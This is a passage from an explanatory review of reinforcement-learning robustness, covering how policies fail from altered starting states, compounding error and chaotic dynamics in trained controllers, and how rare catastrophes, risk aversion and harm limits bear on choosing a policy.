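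Blüml and colleagues had 128 people play 15 of the games to show that the variations weren't simply harder. Each person practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original game for 15 minutes and one variation for another 15. Average scores rose from the original to the variation in 13 of the games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it has a new maze.

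The comparison somewhat favours the people. They always played the variation last, after more practice, and could adjust during play, while the agents' networks were frozen. For Freeway, people were even told on an instruction page that the cars would be stopped. These advantages don't explain why an agent with 200 million frames of training would drop to zero on an easier game, but they do mean that the gap between people and agents is not an exact measure.

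### Policies that barely noticed

The results were very different for Thrower, the simulated throwing arm. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the starting state by 5, 10 or 20, policies trained from 100 different starts still averaged between −49.2 and −51.4, about the same as from normal test starts. Only multiplying it by 100 made a clear difference.

The number of training starts mattered much more than the hundredfold scaling. Policies trained from a single start averaged −101.1 on normal test starts, and those trained from five averaged −52.8. This gain of about 48 points is five times what the best policies lost under the scaling. Each start also came with its own target position, so part of the gain comes from practice with more targets.

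Five training starts aren't always enough. When Zhang and colleagues put five boxes in the scene and told the policy which one to hit, policies trained on 100 starts still did worse on new starts than on their training starts. With a single training start, the score on new starts rose a little and then fell as training went on. The Amidar agents also got worse at edited starts towards the end of their training.

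A factor of 20 may also be a milder change than it sounds, because an arm that starts at 20 times a tiny angle is still close to its usual starting position. The multiplier doesn't add or remove objects.

Real robot hands have also coped well with shifted starts. In *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation*, Feng, Leung and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of hand in simulation to pick up and use scissors or a screwdriver, each from a single human demonstration, then ran the policies on physical hands. For the shifted tests, they moved the tool by up to 5 centimetres in each horizontal direction and turned it by up to 30 degrees.

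| Hand and tool | Successes from the demonstrated position | Successes from shifted positions |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP hand, scissors | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| LEAP hand, screwdriver | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| WUJI hand, screwdriver | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The average distance between the tool's actual and intended paths hardly changed either. It rose from 9.6 to 10.3 millimetres for the WUJI hand and fell from 27.9 to 27.4 millimetres for the LEAP hand with scissors.

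These hardware results are impressive, but the shifted positions, though different from the demonstration, stayed within the range used in training, which was up to 5 centimetres and 30 degrees. Feng and colleagues also did a lot to help the policies succeed. They moved the reference motion along with the tool, so that the hand reached for the tool's new position and then gradually returned to the demonstrated path. During training they varied friction and mass, added errors to the observations, and pushed both the robot and the tool at random.

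The fourth combination, the WUJI hand with scissors, succeeded in 98.7% of simulated episodes and in none of 10 real ones, even from the demonstrated position. Feng and colleagues suspect that the hand's motors and an inaccurate digital model of the scissors caused the failures. A policy can evidently handle shifted starts well and still fail when the physics differs from the simulation.

### What separates fragile policies from sturdy ones

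Of the differences between the studies, the range of training starts has the best support, because three studies varied it while keeping the task the same. In Overcooked, the average under random edits was 46 after extra self-play and 193 after training from varied starts. In Amidar, random opening actions almost doubled the reward from edited starts. In Thrower, five training starts nearly halved the size of the negative score. Each study still used only a limited kind of start, so the results don't show how far outside its training range a policy remains reliable.

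The loss also depends on what the policy observes. Zhang and colleagues trained policies to balance a pole on a cart. Policies that received four numbers, for the position and speed of the cart and the pole, did as well on new starts as on familiar ones. Policies that received images did worse on new starts when they had trained from only a few. The object-based agents in HackAtari fit this pattern. They received information about the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels, and changes of colour hardly affected them, but they still did badly when the gameplay changed.

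The third likely difference is how long the change lasts. An onion on a counter stays there until a cook picks it up, and a filled segment in Amidar stays filled, so the policy faces an unfamiliar input at every step. A displaced tool is unfamiliar only until the hand picks it up and brings it back to the demonstrated path. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the boxers don't fit it very well. They can walk back to their usual sides, yet two of the three policies in the table lost nearly half their score. The task's dynamics can also make small differences grow during an episode, even if every input looks familiar.

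The hands had varied starts, numerical observations and changes that soon disappeared, while the Amidar agent had none of these advantages, so we can't tell from comparing the two which advantage mattered most. No study varied all of them separately.

### What the averages leave out

Most of these results are averages over starts, which give little information about the bad tail. The self-play policies could average 36.1 points in Cross because nearly every random edit leaves a score of around 36, or because 9% of the edited starts do no harm and the other 91% reduce the score to zero. The two cases might need quite different repairs.

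The ambiguity matters even more for policies that seem robust. After two-stage retraining from self-play, the average return in Cross was 279.4 under random edits and 459.7 from the usual start. The lower average could reflect a moderate loss from every start, or normal play from 61% of starts and complete failure from the rest. Wang and Liu report standard errors, but these measure variation between policies, not between starts.

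The HackAtari scores are even less informative about failures. Blüml and colleagues average only the middle half of the episodes, so that a few extreme scores don't distort the result. With 30 episodes, this discards the seven lowest scores, so a policy could score zero in all seven without changing the reported figure.

The robot-hand study reports successes and failures, which gives a failure rate, but 10 trials are too few to estimate it precisely. A policy with a 10% failure rate would still succeed in all 10 trials about 35% of the time. The study also counts all failures equally, so a screwdriver that stops just short of a full turn counts the same as one that the hand drops.

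## Why can a tiny change of start ruin a whole episode?

A small change of start can ruin an episode in two ways. The new start may lie outside the states covered in training, so the policy chooses poor actions that lead even further from those states. Or the start may be familiar, but the policy and the environment together amplify small differences until the episode takes a different course. An onion on an Overcooked counter probably ruins the episode because training didn't cover states like it. A walking robot whose torso starts 0.0005 degrees off is an example of amplification.

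### A habit that works only from the usual start

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) shows how unfamiliarity causes failure in Key2Door, a corridor of seven squares numbered 0 to 6. The agent must fetch a key at one end and open a door at the other. It observes its own square and whether it holds the key. Each step gives a reward of −0.01, and reaching the door gives a reward of 1 if the agent has the key and 0 otherwise. Every training episode begins in square 2.

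Early in training the agent wanders, and sometimes it reaches square 6 without the key. Once it has learned to fetch the key first, it always has the key when it reaches square 6. The network can then ignore the key and rely on the square. If a test episode begins in square 6 without the key, the agent walks straight to the door and earns nothing. Going back for the key would have been worth about 0.76, even to an agent that picks the best action only 90% of the time.

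As the agent improves, it sees less and less evidence against the habit. An agent that moves at random holds the key on 83% of its visits to square 6, while one that picks the best action 90% of the time holds it on 99.9%. The better agent's training therefore contains almost no examples of what happens there without the key. Suau and colleagues saw the effect of this in their earlier experiments on three small gridworlds. PPO's score on the altered test rose at first, then fell as the agent settled on one route. DQN, which also learns from stored past experience, kept its score when it stored 100,000 steps, but not when it stored only the latest 10,000.

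Some algorithms scale each update to the network by the action's expected future reward, which is 1 for entering the door with the key and 0 for entering without it. The rare failure therefore produces no update. Suau's remedy is to scale by the *advantage* instead, which subtracts the average value of the situation as the network represents it. If that representation includes only the agent's square, the two numbers become 0.006 and −0.994 for the 90% agent, so routine successes hardly change the network and a rare failure changes it a lot.

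Agents trained on advantages did well from both the usual and the altered starts, while agents trained on the raw values failed from the altered ones. The benefit vanished when Suau rescaled the advantages within each batch of training data. Most PPO implementations rescale this way by default, which may explain PPO's earlier failures. But the three tasks were built to expose this problem, and Suau draws no conclusion about complex tasks.

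### How errors compound

In Key2Door, one bad step ends the episode. In longer tasks, a bad step leads to another unfamiliar state, where the next action is likely to be bad too. Researchers call this *compounding error* and have studied it most in imitation learning, where a policy learns from an expert's demonstrations. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains that such a policy trains only on states the expert visited, so a small mistake can take the robot to a state the demonstrations don't cover.

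A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether the policy can recover. Suppose an episode has H steps worth up to 1 point each, and the policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step. If every mistake is final, it can cost all the points that remain, so the expected loss is at most

ε · (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εH²/2

With 1,000 steps and one mistake per 10,000 steps, the expected loss is up to 50 points. About 90% of episodes contain no mistake, so the whole loss comes from the other 10%. If the policy can instead recover from any mistake while losing at most μ points, the expected loss is at most εμH, where ε is the mistake rate per step and H is the number of steps. With μ = 20, that is 2 points.

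*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no imitation algorithm can avoid the H² growth, even if it can consult the expert while it learns. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) reports that under one such assumption, recoverability, H² becomes μH for DAgger, a method that runs the learned policy, asks the expert what to do in the states it reaches, and retrains on the answers. The worst case is harsher when actions are continuous, such as motor forces. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) gives tasks in which the loss grows exponentially with episode length, although both the expert and the imitator are simple.

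A reinforcement-learning agent has some protection against a changed start because it trains on the states its own mistakes lead to. That protection weakens as the agent settles on one route and its mistakes become rare. A perturbed start then puts it off the route before it has made any mistake. The agent's reward predictions may not reveal the problem, since the Amidar agent overestimated its future reward most where it earned least.

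### When a familiar start is enough

A small change in the starting state can grow even when the policy misjudges no state. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) gives an example in which the state is one number between −1 and 1. At each step, the policy and environment together multiply the state by a constant, and it stops at −1 or 1 if it reaches either. The penalty for each step is the state's distance from zero.

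Let the constant be 1.051, which is e to the power 0.05. An episode that begins at exactly zero stays there and costs nothing. If it begins at 0.0001, its distance after t steps is

0.0001 · e^(0.05t)

This reaches 1 at t = ln(10,000) / 0.05, or about 184 steps. Every step after that adds a penalty of 1, so the total penalty for a 1,000-step episode is more than 800.

The 0.05 is the *maximal Lyapunov exponent*, the long-run rate at which the gap between two neighbouring paths grows in the fastest-growing direction. If d₀ is the initial gap and dₜ the gap after t steps,

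λ = limit of (1/t) · ln(dₜ / d₀)

where d₀ shrinks towards zero and t grows without bound. A negative exponent means that neighbouring paths converge. With a positive exponent they separate, and starting closer together only delays this. Making the initial gap a hundred times smaller, 0.000001, buys just 92 more steps.

Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, describe 1/λ as the horizon beyond which predictions become effectively meaningless. That horizon is too short when the start is measured precisely. Here 1/λ is 20 steps, and the gap grows only from 0.0001 to 0.00027 in that time.

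A system can have a positive exponent without being chaotic. The example above is only unstable, because its paths run to the edge and stay there. A state with several dimensions has one exponent for each independent direction, and their sum gives the growth rate of a small volume of neighbouring states. The system is chaotic if the largest exponent is positive but the sum is negative. The volume then shrinks while paths keep separating in some directions within a bounded region.

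### Chaos in trained policies

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured these exponents for policies from three algorithms: soft actor-critic (SAC), TD3 and Dreamer V3, which learns a model of its environment and trains the policy on futures predicted by that model. They trained each algorithm with three seeds on each of seven simulated tasks, all deterministic after the start. The three simple tasks were moving a point mass, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging the pole up. The other four were making a two-legged walker stand, walk and run, and making a "cheetah" run.

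To estimate the exponents, they took a normal starting state and made one copy of it per dimension, shifted by 0.0001 in that dimension. Every 10 steps they recorded how much the gap between each copy and the original had grown, then reset the copies to small gaps in perpendicular directions. Without the resets, the gaps would stop being small and all the copies would drift in the direction of fastest growth. They averaged the growth rates over 1,000 steps and 20 starting states.

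In one demonstration, a SAC policy controlled the walker from starting states that differed only in torso angle, by up to 0.0005 degrees either way. The episodes had clearly separated after 50 steps, and their total rewards differed widely. For scale, Dreamer V3 had an exponent of 0.16 on the same walking task, which multiplies a gap between states by about 3,000 in 50 steps.

SAC and TD3 were stable on the three simple tasks, where Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic. All three algorithms were chaotic on the other four. The starting states came from each task's ordinary initial-state distribution, so unfamiliar states can't have started the separation between paths, though they may have made it worse once the paths were far apart. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) likewise describes positive Lyapunov exponents as typical of many continuous-control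 tasks.

Young and Pugeault also tested a controller that does nothing, found exponents of zero, and concluded that the trained policies influence the stability of the system. But a walker that does nothing ends up on the floor, where small differences in its state barely grow, so the comparison doesn't rule out that walking itself is chaotic. Ruling that out would require a policy that walks just as well with a much smaller exponent.

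### Training policies to amplify less

Young and Pugeault first tried to produce such policies by adding a penalty to Dreamer V3. From each state, the learned model generates three possible futures, and the penalty grows with the variance between them. Training therefore balances high reward against low variance.

The exponent fell in six of the seven tasks but became negative only for the point mass. For the walking task, it fell from 0.161 to 0.141, so a gap takes about nine more steps to grow from 0.0001 to 1. The penalised policies were more robust to noisy observations in four of the six tasks in that test. But the improvement didn't match the changes in the exponent. Among those six tasks, the exponent fell most for standing, which showed no clear gain under noise, and it rose for swinging up the pole, which did improve. The penalty may therefore help for some reason other than reduced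 chaos.

*GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) traces part of the problem to the reward. The reward for making a humanoid robot walk depends only on the height, angle and speed of its torso, so it does not directly train the policy to control how the arms and legs move. GIFT runs a trained policy from 128 starts and keeps the path with the highest return. It then fine-tunes the policy, replacing the original reward with one for staying close to that path in every observed dimension.

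The table gives examples from both studies. The last column is the average return over 1,000 steps.

| Policy and task | Exponent | Steps for a gap of 0.0001 to reach 1 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer V3 with penalty, pole swing-up | 0.015 → 0.024 | 618 → 392 | 781 → 866 |
| Dreamer V3 with penalty, walker standing | 0.169 → 0.065 | 55 → 141 | 973 → 962 |
| SAC with GIFT, walker walking | 0.066 → 0.005 | 139 → 1,960 | 976 → 974 |
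| SAC with GIFT, humanoid walking | 0.192 → 0.003 | 48 → 2,709 | 920 → 940 |
| PPO with GIFT, walker walking | 0.046 → 0.053 | 202 → 175 | 961 → 904 |
| PPO with GIFT, humanoid standing | 0.012 → 0.004 | 794 → 2,558 | 84 → 13 |

In the SAC results, the walker earned almost the same return with an exponent fourteen times smaller, so good walking doesn't require the chaos that ordinary training produced. The humanoid also fell over less often.

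Young and Pugeault describe the improvement as roughly tenfold for both SAC and PPO, but their PPO figures don't support this. PPO's exponent went up on the walking task. On the humanoid tasks, PPO had hardly learned anything, yet its exponents were already low, which shows that a policy can be very stable and still fail. They also caution that GIFT may work poorly from starting states unlike those that supplied the reference path. A policy that is insensitive to a change of 0.0001 may still fail after a much larger one.

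### Chaotic motion with a steady return

Paths can separate without affecting the return. Under Dreamer V3's control, the cart and pole moved chaotically but stayed in a region where rewards were high, and the rewards were stable. Young and Pugeault checked this by calculating a separate exponent for the sequence of rewards. It was negative in the three simple tasks and positive in the four harder ones.

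Long episodes can also average the differences away. Rudd-Jones and colleagues illustrate this with the logistic map, a standard example of chaos in which each state determines the next. In one version,

sₜ₊₁ = 4sₜ(1 − sₜ)

Its exponent is ln 2, or 0.69, so two starts 0.0001 apart lead to unrelated states within about 13 steps. But over a long episode, almost all starts visit any given part of the range from 0 to 1 about as often as each other, and the average state is 0.5. If the reward at each step is s, the return over 1,000 steps is about 500, with a standard deviation of only 11 across starts.

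This stability depends on the episode continuing. Suppose the episode ends the first time s exceeds 0.9999, which happens about once in 157 steps. The motion is exactly as chaotic as before, but episodes from two almost identical starts may now last 20 steps and 400 steps, and their returns differ accordingly.

Rudd-Jones and colleagues prove that the distribution of discounted returns can change gradually with the starting state even when individual paths diverge. The proof relies on randomness in how the state changes. In a fully deterministic task, such as those in the walker tests, the condition it requires fails once the paths separate faster than the discount shrinks later rewards.

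### One cluster of returns or two

The shape of the return distribution depends on whether the agent recovers from a slip. For example, a walker might earn 1 point per step for up to 1,000 steps. If it occasionally slips, loses 20 points and recovers, most returns form one cluster between 940 and 1,000. If one start in ten instead makes it fall for good at around step 50, the returns form two clusters, near 50 and 1,000, and the average, 905, lies in the gap between them.

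An irrecoverable error doesn't always create a second cluster. If the falls are spread evenly over the episode, so are the failed returns, and the histogram has a long, thin lower tail. A distinct low cluster appears when failures happen at similar times, as they may when the perturbed start itself causes them, or when the task has a fixed penalty for failure. (A later section explains how to read such histograms.)

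The two routes to failure can combine. Amplification may carry the walker from its normal gait into a posture that was absent from training, and the network then chooses poor actions. An exponent describes only small gaps between trajectories, so it can't capture that second stage.

### Irregular return surfaces

We can picture the return as the height of a surface above all possible starts. On a smooth surface, halving the distance between two close starts roughly halves the difference in return. Wang and colleagues show when this breaks down for discounted returns. Let γ be the discount factor, by which a reward loses value with each step of delay. If λ is greater than −ln γ, the paths separate faster than discounting can compensate, and the best general guarantee is

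difference in discounted return ≤ C · dᵅ, with α = −ln γ / λ

where d is the distance between the starts and C is a constant.

For the common choice γ = 0.99, the threshold is an exponent of about 0.01. At λ = 0.05, α is about 0.2, so making the gap 100,000 times smaller reduces the guaranteed limit only tenfold. The one-number example follows this pattern. Its discounted cost is zero from a start at zero, at least 15 from a start at 0.0001, and at least 1.5 from a start at one billionth. GIFT brought five of SAC's six exponents below the threshold.

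Wang and colleagues call such surfaces fractal, because they can remain jagged however far one zooms in. But if every state gives the same reward, the surface is flat even if the paths diverge. The result also requires episodes that never end. With a finite number of steps and smooth dynamics, the surface is smooth, but after a few hundred steps of amplification it may be so steep that a tester couldn't distinguish it from a jagged one.

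### Small changes to the policy itself

The same inequality holds if the starting state stays fixed and the network's parameters change slightly. The new parameters slightly alter the first action, which leads to a slightly different state, and the system amplifies that difference as it would a difference in the starting state.

In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on simulated robots. They took 600 policies saved during training with TD3, SAC and PPO, and applied 1,000 alternative single-step updates to each, using a different batch of data for each update. They then ran each updated policy once from the same start. The runs were deterministic, so the spread in returns is across a thousand slightly different policies, not repeated episodes of one policy.

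Policies with similar average returns had very different spreads of returns. For some policies, up to about 10% of the updates cut the return to less than half its most common value. In one pair of policies for Hopper, a one-legged robot, the fragile policy had a curved gait that was sometimes faster, while the steadier policy hopped upright.

Rahn and colleagues then compared successful and failed runs from the same neighbourhood. The two usually collected reward at almost the same rate until the failing robot suddenly stumbled. In Walker2D, the robot's fall ended the episode. In HalfCheetah, where a fall doesn't end the episode, the robot got stuck earning little reward, although it sometimes recovered. They also found long lower tails when they repeated the analysis from other states in two of the tasks, so the tails weren't specific to one starting state.

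Rahn and colleagues reduced these failures with a simple filter. Before accepting a training update, they sampled further updates from the new policy, and they rejected the first update if the worst returns after those further updates had become too low. After 40 steps, large drops were rarer than with ordinary TD3, but each decision requires many test episodes.

In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) look for a signal that takes less compute. They give PPO a critic (the part that estimates future reward) that predicts a whole distribution instead of an average, then subtract a penalty from the advantage based on the distribution's shape. One version penalises *kurtosis*, which is high when extreme outcomes are common, and another uses *skewness*, which measures lopsidedness. The table shows the standard deviation of returns after single updates, averaged over ten seeds.

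| Task | PPO | Rejecting updates | Kurtosis penalty | Skewness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 | 98 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 | 288 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 | 142 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 196 | 227 |

The kurtosis penalty narrowed the spread by three quarters in Walker2D and Hopper, at similar average returns, but widened it by more than half in HalfCheetah. Jabs and colleagues suggest that the penalties help where the critic tracks actual returns poorly. This is consistent with the critic tracking returns most closely in HalfCheetah and least closely in Walker2D, but four tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

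It is also unclear why the skewness penalty works. The formula subtracts signed skewness, so it penalises a long upper tail and favours a long lower one, whereas a cautious designer would do the opposite. Jabs and colleagues measured sensitivity to training updates but didn't test the finished policies from perturbed starts.

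## When does a rare catastrophe outweigh a good average?

A rare catastrophe outweighs a good average when its probability times the loss it causes exceeds the other episodes' contribution to expected return. Expected return already includes that product, so in principle it weights rare catastrophes correctly. It can still mislead if the reward understates the harm, the catastrophe doesn't occur in testing, or the harm prevents future returns. Some limits on harm apply regardless of a policy's return.

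### The case for the mean

Suppose an operator runs a policy for many independent episodes, and gains and losses add up. The total return is then close to the number of episodes times the mean return. As long as no single loss can ruin the operator, the operator does better with the higher-mean policy, even if that policy's worst episodes are very bad. A decision-maker who ranks policies by their mean alone is *risk-neutral*.

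Another argument doesn't depend on repetition. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts from a person's preferences between uncertain outcomes and shows when maximizing an expected sum of rewards can represent them. The preferences must satisfy five conditions, four of which come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

One of the four axioms, *continuity*, applies directly to catastrophes. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, there must be some probability p at which they are indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Let A be a successful delivery, B a robot that stays in its dock and C a fatal accident. Continuity then requires that some risk of the accident be small enough to accept for the sake of the delivery, just as people accept a small risk of a fatal accident when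 they drive to the shops.

The theory supports averaging a number that measures how good each outcome really is, but a simulator's reward may not be that number. Flageat and colleagues imagine one robot that cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs otherwise, and another that cooks a decent breakfast every day. Both have the same expected return, yet most users would probably want the consistent one. A defender of the mean can reply that the reward penalizes burnt eggs too little, and that with the right penalty the consistent robot would have the higher mean.

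### One catastrophe in 2,000 episodes

Suppose a successful episode earns 1, a catastrophe costs 10,000, and one episode in 2,000 ends in catastrophe. Then

mean return = (1,999/2,000) · 1 − (1/2,000) · 10,000 ≈ −4

Leaving the machine off earns 0, so nobody who knew these numbers and wanted the highest mean return would run the policy. The policy would break even only if the catastrophe rate fell to about 1 in 10,000.

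But a tester doesn't know the numbers. The chance that a test of 500 episodes contains no catastrophe is (1,999/2,000)⁵⁰⁰, or about 78%.

| Catastrophes in 500 episodes | Probability | Mean return in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 1 |
| One | 19.5% | −19 |
| Two or more | 2.6% | −39 or lower |

Over many tests, the results average out to the true value of −4, but no single test of this size gives a result close to it. Switching to a more pessimistic statistic doesn't help, because in a test without a catastrophe the worst episode also returns 1, and so does the average of the worst 10%.

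Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a car company that decides one at-fault accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. Any policy that fails more than once per 100 million miles then has a negative expected return. To be reasonably confident that its car does better, the company would have to test-drive it for at least that distance. (Later sections cover confidence limits and faster ways to find failures.)

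### Rewards that understate the harm

More testing doesn't help if the reward assigns the wrong value to a catastrophe. If the simulator in the example never gave an episode a return below −10, the mean return would be 0.99, even after a billion episodes.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found errors of this kind in published reward functions. They compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation gave the higher return to the car that crashed.

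They then worked out how much risk each reward function tolerates, using the continuity condition. If G is the return, driving and staying parked are equally good when

G(parked) = p · G(successful trip) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Solving for p gives the crash rate at which driving stops being worthwhile. For all nine reward functions, this rate was higher per kilometre than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. Even the lowest of the nine rates was 2,000 times that estimate. Real-world standards apply to eight of the reward functions, but not to the ninth, which came from work on a racing video game.

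People often defend small crash penalties by arguing that a large one teaches an untrained policy not to move at all. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start training from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Designers would still have to decide what the true value is. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), existing vehicle safety standards don't define safety in a form that designers could use in a reward function.

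### Repeated exposure

If each episode has an independent probability p of catastrophe, the chance of at least one in n episodes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1/2,000, it grows as follows.

| Episodes | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% |
| 100 | 4.9% |
| 500 | 22% |
| 2,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.3% |

Independence between failures is a strong assumption when they depend on the starting state. If a particular kitchen arrangement causes a failure, a household that always arranges its kitchen that way will see the failure every time, and other households may never see it.

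Running more episodes makes a catastrophe more likely, but that alone isn't a reason to stop using the mean to choose a policy, because the total gains grow too. If the catastrophe subtracted only 1,000 points, the mean return would be about 0.5, so 10,000 episodes would earn about 5,000 points on average, even with at least one catastrophe almost certain. Repetition changes the decision when a catastrophe prevents later episodes.

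Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, give the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1% of trips. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip, and the safe route averages 80.

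For N planned trips, however, the expected totals are

direct route: 90 · (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ᴺ)

safe route: 80 · N

The safe route has the higher expected total when 23 or more trips are planned. For 1,000 planned trips, it earns 80,000 points, while the direct route averages about 8,900. Expected return over the robot's whole life therefore gives the right answer here, although Baumann and colleagues use the example to argue against expected return as an objective. Averaging over single trips gives the wrong answer because it ignores that a destroyed robot can't make later deliveries.

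In their other example, the mean is more misleading. An agent starts with 100 points and bets everything on a fair coin each round, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Its expected wealth grows by 5% per round, to about 13,000 points after 100 rounds. But the median agent ends with about half a point, and only 14% of agents finish with more than they started with. The owner of a single agent will almost certainly get less than the mean, though an investor could collect the mean per agent by pooling the winnings of a vast number of independent agents.

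In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) address harm that can't be undone by having the learner maximize the product of its survival chances in each round, rather than their sum. This product is the chance of surviving every round. Survival chances of 1 and 0 over two rounds have the same sum as 0.5 and 0.5, but the product is 0 for the first pair and 0.25 for the second.

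They also show that, in general, a learner must either ask a human mentor for help constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, the learner can ask less often over time. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers a learner that has no mentor but may decline to act. The learner experiments only where it can guarantee that a mistake won't be catastrophic. Many standard methods instead try uncertain actions on the assumption that later gains will make up for early mistakes.

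### Risk-neutral and risk-averse choices

Suppose an operator has three options, and a catastrophe costs 1,000.

| Option | Return without a catastrophe | Chance of catastrophe | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy | 1 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.50 | 22.4 |
| Careful policy | 0.4 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.39 | 3.2 |
| Switched off | 0 | None | 0 | 0 |

A risk-neutral operator picks the fast policy. That choice depends heavily on the probability of a catastrophe and the size of the loss, both of which are hard to know. If the true loss is 1,250, the careful policy has the higher mean return.

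A *risk-averse* rule gives up some of the mean for a narrower spread or a better tail. Flageat and colleagues suggest the score

mean − α · spread

where the user chooses α, and α = 0 gives back the mean. If the spread is the standard deviation and α is 0.1, the careful policy wins with 0.07, while the fast one scores −1.74. At α = 0.2, the careful policy falls to −0.24, and the rule recommends leaving the machine off. A modest change in a number with no obvious correct value thus decides whether anything runs at all.

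How spread is measured matters just as much. Flageat and colleagues mainly use the median distance from the median, which is zero for all three options because more than half of each option's episodes have the same return. Their score would therefore favour the fast policy whatever the value of α.

Risk aversion can't make up for a lack of data. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), a simulated car can take a shortcut that beats the detour on average but ends in a crash in about 27% of drives. An agent with a risk-averse objective still drove unsafely when its data contained few observations of the hazard, because it relied on a single estimate of the crash probability. An agent that allowed for every probability consistent with the data stayed safe throughout. The problem gets worse farther into the tail because, as Pérez Mendoza and Godin note in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware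 reinforcement learning* (2026), fewer observations inform the estimate there.

Training on the worst episodes can prevent a policy from finding the safe option. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) use a maze in which the short path has the best average return, but a guard on it sometimes demands a large payment. The long path avoids the guard and has the best tail of returns. A standard risk-averse algorithm learns only from, say, the worst 5% of episodes, in which the agent either met the guard or never reached the goal, so it never trains on successful trips along the long path. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success" and reduce it by training on all episodes at first and gradually narrowing to the worst ones.

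The same standard algorithm made a simulated car keep too much distance from the vehicle ahead. But a risk-averse policy can be selectively cautious. In *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning* (2026), a robot is penalized more for moving when it carries a larger payload, so long trips with a full load produce the worst outcomes. The risk-averse policy shortened those trips but made a few extra visits to a transmission point.

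Researchers disagree about how far risk aversion can be built into the reward while the agent still maximizes the mean return. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes an earlier claim that a single reward can represent risk-averse preferences. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that a reward based only on the current step can't express most risk-sensitive tasks.

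Bowling and colleagues give an example in which an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the penalty on variance is large enough, the best plan is to choose the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. An agent that can't observe the first reward can't follow this plan. Adding that reward to the state solves the problem, so the limitation comes partly from what the agent observes.

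### Limits on harm

A *constraint* rules out policies that exceed a maximum level of harm, and only the remaining policies are compared by return. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites such a limit in aviation, the US target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The European Union approves an automated driving system only if the manufacturer documents that the system is free from unreasonable risk.

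Rabanser and colleagues apply the same idea to AI agents that browse the web or handle customer requests. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the harm from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and catastrophically in the remaining 1%. They also argue that how reliable an agent must be should depend on whether someone checks its work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its output, but unacceptable when it works without review.

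A limit on the catastrophe rate can rank policies inconsistently. With a limit of 1 catastrophe per 10,000 episodes, the careful policy in the example passes and the fast one fails. But an operator could use the fast policy in 18% of episodes and the careful one in the rest, stay within the limit on average, and raise the mean from 0.39 to 0.41. The rule therefore ranks the careful policy above the fast one, but ranks a mixture of the two above the careful policy alone. Bowling and colleagues show that reversals like this violate *independence*, the condition that mixing two options with the same third option shouldn't change which is better. A limit per episode also doesn't cap total harm, since a million episodes at this limit would still produce about 100 catastrophes.

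A limit can also be too strict. In the example, the only way to meet a limit of 1 catastrophe per million episodes is to switch the machine off. That is harmless there, but in reality something else usually does the job, and it has its own risks. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes a 2017 forecast by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. In their model, introducing self-driving cars when they are slightly better than human drivers, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. The forecast is old, but it makes the right comparison, because a limit should take account of the harm that continues while the machine is off.

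### The price of caution in satellite inspection

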